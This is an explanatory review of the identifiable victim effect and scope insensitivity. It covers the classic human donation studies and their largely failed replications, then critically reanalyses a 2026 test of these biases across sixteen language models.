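# The identifiable victim effect and scope insensitivity in language models

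## What the two effects are and how they are measured

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a specific, described victim than to victims presented as statistics. Scope insensitivity is the tendency for a valuation to change little when the number of people affected changes a lot. Psychologists and economists first studied both effects in human donors, and researchers now look for them in large language models.

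A typical test uses two prompts. Both begin by telling the model that it has earned $5.00 for completing a survey and may donate any whole number of dollars to the charity Save the Children. One prompt describes Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who is desperately poor and may starve, and says that the money will go to her. The other lists facts about a food crisis: shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi, a 42 percent drop in Zambia's maize production, four million Angolans driven from their homes, and more than 11 million Ethiopians in need of food. The test measures whether the model names a larger donation for Rokia, though no money is actually donated. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, gave this pair of prompts to sixteen models, adapting the texts from an experiment on people by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*.

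### How victims are described, and how many there are

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the underlying distinction, between an individual life and statistical lives, in 1968. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) open *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* with his example. When the public hears that a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, people flood the post office with small change for her. Few give money when they hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will decay and slightly more people will die.

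Donation studies use "statistical victims" a little more loosely, to mean people in need whom an appeal describes only by numbers or as an anonymous group. The children in Malawi are already hungry, whereas nobody could yet identify Schelling's future hospital patients.

Jenni and Loewenstein separate four differences between identified and statistical victims. Identified victims are more vivid. Their deaths are usually certain unless somebody acts, while statistical deaths are a matter of probability. They make up the whole group at risk, as when one child is trapped in a well, so a rescuer can save everybody in it. And the decision about them comes after the accident, when questions of blame and responsibility arise, while the decision about statistical victims comes before it. A test that compares an appeal about Rokia with one about the food crisis changes more than one of these at a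 time.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested a minimal form of identification. Students who had kept a $10 stake could share it with a student who had lost theirs. Some drew the recipient's number from a bag before deciding how much to share, and others drew it just after. Neither group learned anything else about the recipient, so any difference in giving had to come from whether the recipient had already been chosen.

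Scope insensitivity and related effects concern the number of victims instead. In psychic numbing, concern per victim weakens as the number of victims grows. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton coined the term for the lack of feeling about the mass deaths at Hiroshima, according to *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on data visualisation. Psychophysical numbing is the narrower tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more lives are at risk.

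Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, explains scope insensitivity with a curve from research on the senses, where the strength of a sensation often grows as a power of the stimulus. With an exponent of 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If concern for lives followed this curve, saving 100 people would feel worth ten times as much as saving one, and the 88th life would add about 5% as much as the first.

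On that curve the total still rises. Compassion fade, as Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) use the term in *Compassion Fade*, is instead a decrease in feeling and in giving as the number of needy people goes up, possibly starting with the second person. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, also distinguish value that rises ever more slowly from compassion that collapses, but they count both as scope insensitivity.

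A model can show one effect without the other. It might show only the identifiable victim effect, giving Rokia $4 and the food crisis $2 but valuing a hundred rescues at exactly a hundred times one. Another model might show only scope insensitivity, giving $3 to every appeal, named or anonymous, however many people need help. The Rokia pair compares one named child with anonymous millions, so it can't show whether a model prefers named victims or smaller numbers of victims. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) separates these preferences with two comparisons. The first is between three identified patients and three unidentified ones, so only the description differs. The second is between one identified patient and three unidentified ones, so favouring the identified patient means saving two fewer people. Description and number can also interact.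 The singularity effect is the finding that identification raises giving for a single victim but not for a group.

### People in need, people helped, and what $5 can do

Tests of scope insensitivity often mix three quantities: how many people are in need, how many the action would help, and how much one donor can give.

Suppose $5 feeds one child for a week. It does so in a village with ten hungry children, and it does so in a region with a million. The gift achieves the same thing in both places, so a donor who gives $5 to each has neglected nothing. Nor could gifts keep pace with need if the donor wanted them to. Somebody who gives $1 when one child is hungry would owe a million dollars to the region, out of a budget of $5. (The size of the need can still matter indirectly, for instance as a hint about whether other donors will fill the gap.)

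A rescue is different because the number that changes is the number of people saved. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or a raft with five people on it, the value of the trip plausibly depends on how many people it saves.

| Case | People in need | People the act helps | Value if each person counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 gift, village | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| $5 gift, region | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
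| Lifeboat goes to the swimmer | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Lifeboat goes to the raft | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Researchers easily switch between these columns. Slovic's curve plots lives saved on its axis, but he moves directly from it to the claim that one life matters less against the background of a larger threat, which is about lives at risk. Västfjäll and colleagues illustrate numbing with a woman whom a donation could save, first as the only person in danger and then as the 88th. The donation helps one person in both scenarios. If lives count equally, giving her less in the second is hard to defend, but giving her the same amount does not show a failure to respond to scale. Erlandsson's test of proportions also keeps the number helped constant, comparing a project that can help six out of six patients with one that can help six out of a hundred.

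A cleaner design states how many people the money would save. In one of Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler's tasks, participants played a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each flood project. Each project would save a stated number of people, from 1 to 10,903. The budget still limits the responses, because a participant who offers more than about £9 to save one person cannot offer the same amount per person for 10,903 people.

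### Bias relative to what?

Slovic's usual benchmark is that if every life has equal value, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. Slovic also describes a rival view, in which large losses of life count for more than their proportional share because they threaten the survival of a whole community. In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek instead gave numbers less weight than the benchmark does. He would flip a fair coin to choose between rescuing one person and rescuing five others. Hirose, in *Schelling on Numbers*, calls this view counterintuitive but takes it seriously as a problem for critics of utilitarianism.

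Writers also disagree about making a special effort to save known victims. Some of those whom Jenni and Loewenstein review deplore it as irrational, and others praise it as humanizing. Schelling did not think it economically irrational. In an example that Econlib retells, a community spends millions to save a trapped miner but refuses to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save a life every year. Schelling's explanation was that the community values the two purchases differently.

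So "bias" is safe only as shorthand for a departure from a benchmark that the writer states each time. For the Rokia pair, giving equal weight to each life implies equal gifts, provided that a dollar does as much good by either route. A model that gives more to the food crisis than to Rokia also departs from that benchmark.

### Reading the results

In separate evaluation a judge sees each case alone, while in joint evaluation the judge sees two or more together and can compare them. Erlandsson explains why this matters with an experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee on two second-hand dictionaries, one with 5,000 entries and in mint condition, the other with 10,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the intact one would pay more, but people who saw both would pay more for the bigger one. Anybody can see that a torn cover is bad, but 10,000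 entries means little without something to compare it with, and the same is true of a number of victims. Forced choice is a stricter kind of joint evaluation, in which the judge must pick one option and can't declare a tie.

Separate evaluation in human studies usually means that different people judge each case, but the same model can judge every case in a separate prompt. If nothing carries over between prompts, the model doesn't know that the cases are being compared. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel, either with one outcome per prompt or with all the outcomes in a single prompt.

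Researchers usually report the gap between two conditions as Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Small and Loewenstein's experiment with the bag provides an example of the calculation. The 39 students who drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give gave an average of $3.42 (standard deviation $2.51). The 37 who drew it afterwards gave an average of $2.12 (standard deviation $1.79). The pooled variance is (38 × 6.30 + 36 × 3.20) / 74, or about 4.79, so the pooled standard deviation, s, is about 2.19. Dividing the $1.30 difference in means by s gives a d of about 0.59. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

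That rule of thumb works poorly for models. In the student experiment, s reflects how much people differ from one another. For a single model, it reflects how much the answers vary across repeated runs and rewordings, and that variation may be very small. A gap of one dollar gives d = 0.5 when s is $2 and d = 5 when s is 20 cents, even though the recipient gains one dollar in both cases.

Ceiling effects, in which answers pile up at the top of the allowed range and information is lost, make this worse in two ways. If a model gives the full $5 to both Rokia and the food crisis, we can't tell what it would have given with $100. If only the gifts to Rokia reach the ceiling, the variation in that condition disappears, which inflates d. Raiyan reports a d of 6.37 for one model that gave the named child $5 almost every time, and rightly treats the figure as an artefact.

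Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is, can reverse a result. At zero the model nearly always gives its likeliest answer, while at higher settings less likely answers also appear. Suppose a model at temperature 1 answers the Rokia prompt with $3 in 60 percent of runs and $5 in the rest, and answers the food-crisis prompt with $4 in 60 percent of runs and $1 in the rest. At temperature zero it gives more to the crisis, $4 against $3 for Rokia. At 0.7 the likelier answer comes up about 64 percent of the time, and the model gives more to Rokia on average, $3.72 against $2.92 for the crisis. Raiyan ran every test at both 0.0 and 0.7.

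The type of model also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, so given the Rokia prompt it may continue the questionnaire or ramble instead of naming a sum. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting draws similar reasoning from an ordinary model by asking it to write out its steps first. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is an obvious way to test whether the later training creates or enlarges an effect, but Raiyan warns that such pairs can differ in other ways too, including the mix of training data.

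### Why it matters for models

Raiyan lists medical triage assistants, grant evaluators and charitable-giving advisers among the uses that make the question practical. A foundation might have a model score ten thousand applications, each in its own prompt, with some opening with a child's story and others with a table of infection rates. A modest preference for stories would affect every score and shift money towards the applicants who write them, whereas the members of a human panel have different biases. Models also write charitable appeals, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that these drew larger donations than appeals written by people, though the difference was very small.

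A person who gives their own $5 to Rokia doesn't have to justify the choice to anyone. Jenni and Loewenstein make roughly this point, that whether the identifiable victim effect is defensible may matter little for individual decisions but matters a great deal when someone uses identifiable victims to justify a policy. A model that scores grants or ranks patients belongs with the policy case, because the money and lives at stake are other people's.

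## What the human experiments found and how well they have replicated

Most tests of these effects in language models are based on a small set of experiments on people, many of which had only a few dozen participants per condition. Later researchers repeated several of these experiments with much larger samples and often got different results. Whether a model behaves "like people" therefore depends a good deal on which human study it is compared with.

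### A chosen family and a named child

In the experiment with the numbered bag, drawing the recipient first mostly changed how much students gave. About the same share gave nothing in both conditions (15 and 19 percent), but 46 percent gave at least half of their $10 when the recipient had already been drawn, compared with 19 percent when the recipient had not.

Small and Loewenstein then tested the idea outside the laboratory. At the airport, shopping centres and other public places in Pittsburgh, they paid 234 people $5 each to fill in a survey and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes for needy families. The letter described four families who had applied for a house. In one version the charity had already chosen the neediest family, and in the other it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the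 charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, and 69.5 percent gave something in the first case, compared with 56.9 percent in the second.

The effect in the field was about d = 0.26, less than half the 0.59 found in the laboratory, and was barely statistically significant. The laboratory figure is also less certain than it would be with 76 independent gifts, because Small and Loewenstein assigned students to conditions in groups of ten, and students in the same session may behave alike for reasons unrelated to their condition.

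The experiments with Rokia identified the victim much more fully, with a letter that included her photograph, which a text-only prompt leaves out. Donors also gave away real cash. For *Sympathy and callousness*, experimenters approached people on a university campus in Pennsylvania and paid them the $5 in one-dollar bills.

In the first of four studies, half of the 121 participants began with a short lesson explaining the identifiable victim effect, that people typically react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. The lesson's example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and attracted over $700,000 in donations. In the fourth study, participants filled in a questionnaire instead. Some did arithmetic, such as working out how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down their feelings, for example by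 giving the one word that best described their reaction to the word "baby".

| Study | What came before or with the appeal | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (121 people) | Nothing | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 3 (159 people) | Nothing | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| 3 | Statistics added to Rokia's story | $1.43 | – |
| 4 (165 people) | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
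| 4 | Arithmetic questions | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Teaching people about this inconsistency closed the gap between the two appeals, almost entirely by lowering gifts to Rokia. Adding the famine statistics to her story also lowered gifts, even though readers then knew more about the need.

The second study, with 99 people, tested whether participants had taken the lesson as a hint that they were supposed to give Rokia less. Half read that people react more strongly to specific victims, and the other half read that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and all four average donations fell between $1.00 and $1.43. But every participant read some version of the lesson, so the study could not confirm that the lesson lowers giving.

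The arithmetic result has a similar gap because the fourth study had no group that skipped the questionnaires. The study therefore cannot show on its own whether arithmetic reduced gifts to Rokia or thinking about feelings increased them. However, the $2.34 given after the feeling questions is very close to the $2.38 given to Rokia in the third study without such a questionnaire, which suggests that arithmetic reduced the gifts.

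The original effect was large. In the first study, the $1.66 difference in average donations between the groups that received no lesson corresponds to a Cohen's d of nearly 0.9, assuming donations varied about as much in the no-lesson statistics group as among everyone who read the statistics. However, each average comes from only about 30 to 50 people.

### One child or eight

Rokia's story differs from the famine statistics in two ways, because it describes a victim and is about only one. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied these separately. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on an expensive new drug. The drug would cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in either case, so the cost per child was one-eighth as much for the group. Some students learned nothing more, while others learned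 the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a photograph.

When the children were identified by name, age and photograph, students said they would give an average of 83.90 shekels to the single child and 43.48 to the group of eight. With no identifying details, the averages were 47.17 and 44.11. Identification nearly doubled the stated gift to one child but did not increase the stated gift to eight, a pattern called the singularity effect. The photograph seems to have mattered a great deal. Students said they would give 73.19 shekels to a single child identified only by age and name, but their answers varied so widely that this average did not differ significantly from any of the others.

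These were hypothetical gifts. Kogut and Ritov also ran a version with real money, in which 78 students had just earned ten shekels each. Those who read about one identified child gave 6.37 shekels, and those who read about the identified group gave 3.22. A further experiment with 153 students, which Kogut and Ritov (2005) report in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, produced an even wider gap of 10.7 shekels against 5.0. Here identification actually reduced gifts to the group. (The preference for the single child reversed when students had to choose between the two causes.)

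A donor could have a sensible reason for favouring the single child, because the design holds the total cost constant and so makes that child's position look more desperate. If eight families share a bill of 1.5 million shekels, each has to find less than 200,000, and they may manage without strangers' help. One family facing the whole bill probably can't. Kogut and Ritov therefore ran follow-up surveys on whether people thought the money could be raised.

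In their 2014 experiments, Västfjäll and colleagues tested the smallest possible increase in the number of victims, from one child to two. According to *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, people gave most when they read about Rokia alone, and less when they read about her together with a second child, Moussa. This is compassion fade in its strictest form, and it is a stronger claim than the singularity effect, because identifying the victims could fail to increase donations to a group even if adding a second child did not lower the total given.

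### The same number of lives saved in a larger camp

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, kept the number of people saved constant and varied the number at risk. They asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small developing country, choosing among programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by supplying clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a road programme and a jobs programme, rather than with the other water programme, on a scale from −6 (strongly prefer the other programme) to +6 (strongly prefer the water programme).

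The average rating was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. The difference is statistically reliable but is only about two thirds of a point on a thirteen-point scale. When later asked directly, 44 percent said that it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent preferred the larger. Among 22 students who said that the camps were equally good, the small one still had a higher average rating, 0.93 against 0.41, though that difference could more easily be due to chance.

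A large camp might be a worse place to send water because a scarce supply could start a riot, or because survivors could catch cholera again from their neighbours. But only one student mentioned riots, and seven mentioned contagion, several of them as a reason to prefer the *larger* camp.

In a second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. The plane might raise the share of the need met from 5 to 50 percent in the small camp, and from 5 to 7 percent in the large camp. Students again saw more benefit where fewer people were at risk. Because they were shown the percentages, this version probably tests a preference for solving most of a problem as much as numbness to large numbers. In a third study, people said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding. They set a much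 higher minimum for diseases with more potential victims.

### Birds, reptiles and surveys that do find sensitivity

In the best-known demonstration of scope insensitivity, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked survey respondents what they would pay for nets to cover oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. The number of birds varied between respondents. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by a tenth.

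Kogut and Ritov cite two related results. Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene found no significant rise in willingness to pay when the number of human lives saved went up tenfold. Daniel Kahneman and Ritov found that people would pay more to address a threat to turtles on the Mexican coast than a threat to all reptiles there, turtles included.

Economists who use such surveys to value public goods have long disputed that the bird result is typical. Richard Carson reviewed the evidence in 1997 and concluded that most surveys that tested for scope found significantly higher values for the larger good. These findings conflict with the bird study less than they seem to, because a modest increase is enough to pass the usual test. If respondents offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $120 to save 200,000, a large enough sample would show clear sensitivity to scope, even though the value per bird would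 have fallen from four cents to less than a tenth of a cent. Surveys that find sensitivity therefore count mainly against the claim that people ignore numbers, and less against the claim that people respond to them much less than proportionally.

In experiments by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich that Kogut and Ritov describe, people who relied on feeling reacted to whether a problem existed but hardly to its size, while the valuations of people who relied on calculation rose roughly in line with quantity.

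### Larger samples, smaller effects

Replication problems appeared early. In 1990, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that physicians were more likely to order an extra test when considering an individual patient than when considering a group of comparable patients. Michael DeKay and colleagues tried to reproduce this in 2000 and 2003 and failed both times. Kogut and Ritov replied, reasonably, that these studies identified the patient by initials at most, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to a child with a name and a face.

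Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis is more damaging, because it covers the kind of appeal that charities use. They combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a d of about 0.10. For groups of victims, the correlation was close to zero. If people can donate up to $5 and the standard deviation is about $2, a d of 0.10 is a difference of about 20 cents. An experiment needs roughly 1,570 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this small. With 30 people per group, a result reaches significance only if chance has inflated it several times over, and journals have tended to print significant results.

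Even 20 cents may be an overestimate. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three largest experiments in the meta-analysis found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the meta-analysis data with a correction for publication bias, the average correlation fell to 0.002, which is less than a cent on the same $5 scale.

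Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia research. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists this as a failure in its entry for *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3 percent. For two equal groups, that limit corresponds to a d of about 0.11, compared with nearly 0.9 in the original. If people give no more to a named child than in response to statistics, a lesson or an arithmetic exercise cannot reduce the difference.

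Majumder and colleagues repeated the second of Kogut and Ritov's hypothetical studies, which compared one child with eight children, either identified by name, age and picture or left unidentified. They preregistered their plan and recruited 2,003 Americans online, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions. About half of those read versions that matched the four original conditions, and the others read about children described as American or Russian.

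| Study | One child, identified | One child, unidentified | Eight children, identified | Eight children, unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov (112 students) | 52.9 shekels | 36.1 shekels | 29.9 shekels | 45.4 shekels |
| Majumder and colleagues (930 people) | $2.75 | $2.85 | $2.72 | $2.70 |

The study did not find this pattern. For a single child, the effect of identification was d = −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.13. The interval excludes the 0.62 that Majumder and colleagues calculate for the original but includes Lee and Feeley's 0.10, so the study can't show whether a very small effect exists.

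Two departures from the original might have hidden a real effect. Kogut and Ritov let people name any sum, whereas the replication offered whole dollars from $0 to $5, and many people chose the maximum. Also, for privacy reasons, Kogut and Ritov could supply only distorted versions of the children's photographs, which they advised against using. The photographs are the stronger objection, because the original effect was clear only when students saw a picture. The dollar scale was still sensitive enough to show that Americans would give more to American children than to Russian ones, with averages of $2.80 and $2.22 for the groups of eight.

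Supporters of the effect can also answer that it depends on circumstances. In *How far is the suffering?*, Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018) asked 215 Israeli students to imagine a sick child from their own neighbourhood, their town or somewhere in their country. The amount students said they would give to an unidentified child fell with distance, while the amount for a child with a name and a picture held steady. Across all distances, they said they would give the identified child 90 shekels and the unidentified one 75, a difference just short of statistical significance. If distance matters in this way, a name should help most when the victim is far away. However, the appeal that failed to replicate was for a distant victim, Rokia, who lives in Mali.

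Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, in *Numbing or sensitization?*, tried to replicate the first two of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' studies. FORRT's entry for *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* classes the outcome as mixed, but three separate attempts at the first study, the camp experiment with pairs of programmes, found the opposite of the original result: people valued saving the 4,500 lives *more* when more people were at risk.

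The evidence on compassion fade conflicts. A 2019 meta-analysis by Marcus Butts and colleagues found that people were, on average, less willing to help as the number of victims grew. Many of the contrary results are newer. Those listed by Majumder and colleagues include a 2022 experiment in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and two from 2023, one in which three adults in need attracted more help than one adult did and another in which people donated larger shares of their money when more children were affected. Any bias in the published studies also carries over into a meta-analysis, and correcting for such bias erased the average effect that Lee and Feeley found.

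Two reports from July 2026 are consistent with this pattern. A team led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam checked which findings about charitable giving replicate. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that the identifiable victim effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anybody knows the results. "Unit asking", which has donors consider what they would give to help one person before they decide what to give for the whole group, did hold up. It seems to work by making the number of people in need harder to overlook.

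*Evaluating Affective Objectives* showed 460 people one of three videos about hunger in Somalia and let them donate part of a real $2 bonus. Viewers gave an average of $1.02 after stories and photographs of individuals, $0.86 after charts and statistics, and $0.75 after a mixture of the two. The stories did not raise significantly more than the statistics, but they did raise significantly more than the mixture. The second result resembles the third Rokia study, in which adding famine statistics to a child's story reduced giving. However, this is a single study with slightly fewer participants than planned, and the mixed video included only half of each kind of material so that it would be the same length as the others. Cutting the stories may have reduced giving as much as adding statistics did.

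### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why people might respond this way. The first is emotional. A specific child is more upsetting than a number, and people give when they are upset. The second is perceived impact, because $5 seems like real help for one girl but almost nothing for three million people. The third is the reference-group explanation, which holds that people react more to high proportions than to large totals, and saving a single identified victim saves 100 percent of her group. The fourth is that people may deliberately suppress compassion before it develops because they expect that caring about a large crisis will be painful or expensive.

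The evidence doesn't single out any of these explanations. Kogut and Ritov found more distress over a single identified child than over an unidentified one (5.3 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale), but no such difference for groups. In the first 2007 study, readers of Rokia's story gave more than twice as much as readers of the statistics but did not report significantly stronger feelings. Majumder and colleagues found that people who felt more distress were willing to give more, but identification didn't change how much distress they felt. When Jenni and Loewenstein tested their four proposed causes, only the reference group received strong support. Small and Loewenstein doubted that it could fully explain the effect and designed the bag experiment partly for that reason, since the pool of possible recipients is the same whether the draw comes before or after the gift. If people deliberately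 avoid feeling compassion for groups, their compassion should recover when nobody asks for help. In the 2022 experiment with eight children, compassion was higher for the group whether or not a request for help followed.

### Which results can serve as a benchmark

The best-supported human result is that when people judge one case at a time, their valuations grow much less than in proportion to the number affected. The bird survey shows this, and surveys that pass scope tests are usually compatible with it. Majumder and colleagues' replication also fits, since people offered about the same to one child as to eight, even though the same total would have saved all eight. The $5 limit makes this weaker evidence than an open question would have provided. Studies differ on whether giving stays flat, rises a little or falls from the second victim onward. A model that gives equal amounts to one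 and to eight is therefore within the human range, but if a model's gifts drop sharply at two, it is much less certain that people do the same.

The sensible benchmark for the effect of identification alone is a d between zero and 0.1. If a model gives half a standard deviation more to a named child than to victims described by statistics, its effect is far larger than the best available evidence shows in people, provided that the two standard deviations are comparable. The singularity effect did not replicate in its largest direct test, and researchers should not treat it as established until someone repeats that test with clear photographs and an open-ended donation.

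The direction of the effect in the camp experiment is not settled, so it gives no clear result to compare a model with. The effects of the lesson and the arithmetic questions are still interesting as predictions, but they come from small groups and depend on a preference for Rokia that later researchers could not find. A model whose donations closely matched the 2007 averages would resemble the few hundred people in Pennsylvania more than the thousands in the later studies.

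## One named child or millions: donation tests on sixteen models

The first large test of the identifiable victim effect in language models appeared in April 2026. Raiyan ran ten experiments on sixteen models from nine organisations and collected 51,955 usable answers. The pooled effect in the main experiment was d = 0.223, about twice the 0.10 that Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis found in people.

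Several of the models probably give more to a named child. But the pooled figure is much less reliable than one would expect from the number of answers, and the larger gifts may be due more to what the appeal promises than to the child's identity.

### The set-up

Experiment 1 uses the Rokia and food-crisis prompts adapted from the 2007 study. The model first chooses how much of its $5 to give. It then rates, from 1 to 5, how upsetting the situation is, how sympathetic and how touched it felt, how much moral responsibility it has to help, and how appropriate it is to give money. Finally, it gives a brief explanation.

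Raiyan wrote five versions of each appeal so that the results wouldn't depend on a single text. The named-child versions describe Rokia; Moussa, a nine-year-old boy from Niger; Amina from Ethiopia; Ibrahim from Zambia; and Fatou from Malawi. The statistical versions reword the same facts about the famine. Raiyan ran each version three times at temperature zero and ten times at 0.7, so a full set of results for one model has 65 answers about named children and 65 about the statistics.

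Experiments 2 to 6 keep the same two appeals and add something, such as a lesson about the effect or an instruction to reason step by step. Experiments 7 and 8 change the number of victims. Experiment 9 describes a single child in more and more detail, and Experiment 10 compares victims in the United States, Moldova and Mali.

### How far the models differ

The gap in the table is the average gift to the named child minus the average gift in response to the statistics. A dash means Raiyan lists no result.

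| Model | Named child | Statistics | d | Gap at temperature 0 | Gap at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | +$0.17 | +$2.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −$0.40 | +$2.20 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | +$1.60 | +$0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | +$0.40 | +$1.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | $4.29 | $3.40 | 1.00 | +$1.20 | +$0.80 |
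| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | +$0.40 | +$0.80 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | – | +$0.75 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.30 | +$0.40 | $0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 | $0.00 | −$0.20 |
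| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −$0.20 | $0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | $0.00 | −$0.40 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Base | $1.40 | $3.00 | −0.70 | +$0.75 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | +$0.40 | −$1.00 |

In Raiyan's tests, eight models gave significantly more to the named child, while DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 gave significantly more in response to the statistics. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct gave $5 every time, and excluding them raises the pooled d to 0.265. Three more models always gave the named child $5, so the $5 maximum may have reduced the difference between their donations in the two conditions.

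Nearly all the models were more generous than the people in the 2007 study, which leaves less room for a named child to receive more.

Ranking the models by d can mislead. LLaMA 3 70B Base and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same gap, 86 and 87 cents, but d is 0.47 for the first and 1.00 for the second because the base model's answers vary more.

Raiyan sorts the models into types. "Hyper-empathic" models give far more to the named child, "rationally inverted" ones have supposedly learned to prefer the greater total need, and "safety-clamped" ones stay at $5. Some of these labels are based on very little evidence. Kimi K2.5 is at the top of the table with only 35 answers, while most models have 130. In its twenty answers at temperature 0.7, it always gave $5 to the child and $3 in response to the statistics. Twenty answers are enough for only one version of each appeal, run ten times.

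Claude Opus 4.6 gave $3 in 127 of its 130 answers. The other three were gifts of $2 to one of the named children at temperature zero, and they alone produce its d of −0.30. Raiyan attributes this result to a training objective that puts utilitarian fairness first, which is a lot to build on three answers. (LLaMA 3 8B Base often failed to answer in a readable form, and Raiyan sensibly draws no conclusion from it.)

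The models' ratings of their own feelings add little. In *Sympathy and callousness*, among people who had received no lesson, feelings correlated more strongly with gifts for Rokia (0.55) than for the statistics (0.39). In the models, the correlation was weaker for named children (0.35) than for the statistics (0.59), though the $5 ceiling probably weakens the correlation for named children, as Raiyan notes. The required format also puts the donation before the ratings, so a model that answers directly has already chosen a sum when it rates its sympathy, and may choose ratings to match.

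### The pooled effect seems to cover half the answers

Raiyan reports that models gave an average of $4.06 to named children and $3.79 in response to the statistics, a gap of 27 cents. In an appendix that splits the same experiment by temperature, the averages are lower and closer together.

| Temperature | Answers | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 876 | $3.62 | $3.32 | 0.24 |
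| 0.7 | 2,850 | $3.52 | $3.40 | 0.10 |

No weighting of these two rows can produce $4.06. Weighting them by number of answers gives about $3.55 and $3.38, a gap of 17 cents and a d of roughly 0.13.

The most likely explanation is that the main figures leave out about half of the data. Experiment 1 has 3,726 usable answers, but the per-model results in the appendix add up to only 1,823. The p-value Raiyan reports, 2 × 10⁻⁶, also fits the smaller count. A d of 0.223 gives that p-value with about 1,820 answers, but with all 3,726 it would be closer to 10⁻¹¹. By subtraction, the remaining answers average about $3.05 for named children and $2.99 for the statistics, so the effect almost disappears in that half of the experiment.

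It isn't clear what distinguishes the two halves. The plan for Experiment 1 also varied the model's role and whether the question was about the model's own gift, what a typical person should give or what to advise somebody else. With five versions and thirteen runs, 130 answers per model leave room for only one combination of role and question. Perhaps the other half comes from prompts that told the model to answer as a participant in a study. Experiments 2 to 7 used that role throughout, and gifts there also average about $3. A role can matter this much, since *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of classic psychological effects in models, found that a single persona sentence can erase, dampen or invert an effect.

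With a d of 0.13, the models as a group would show an effect close to Lee and Feeley's estimate for people rather than twice as large, though still above the estimate corrected for publication bias.

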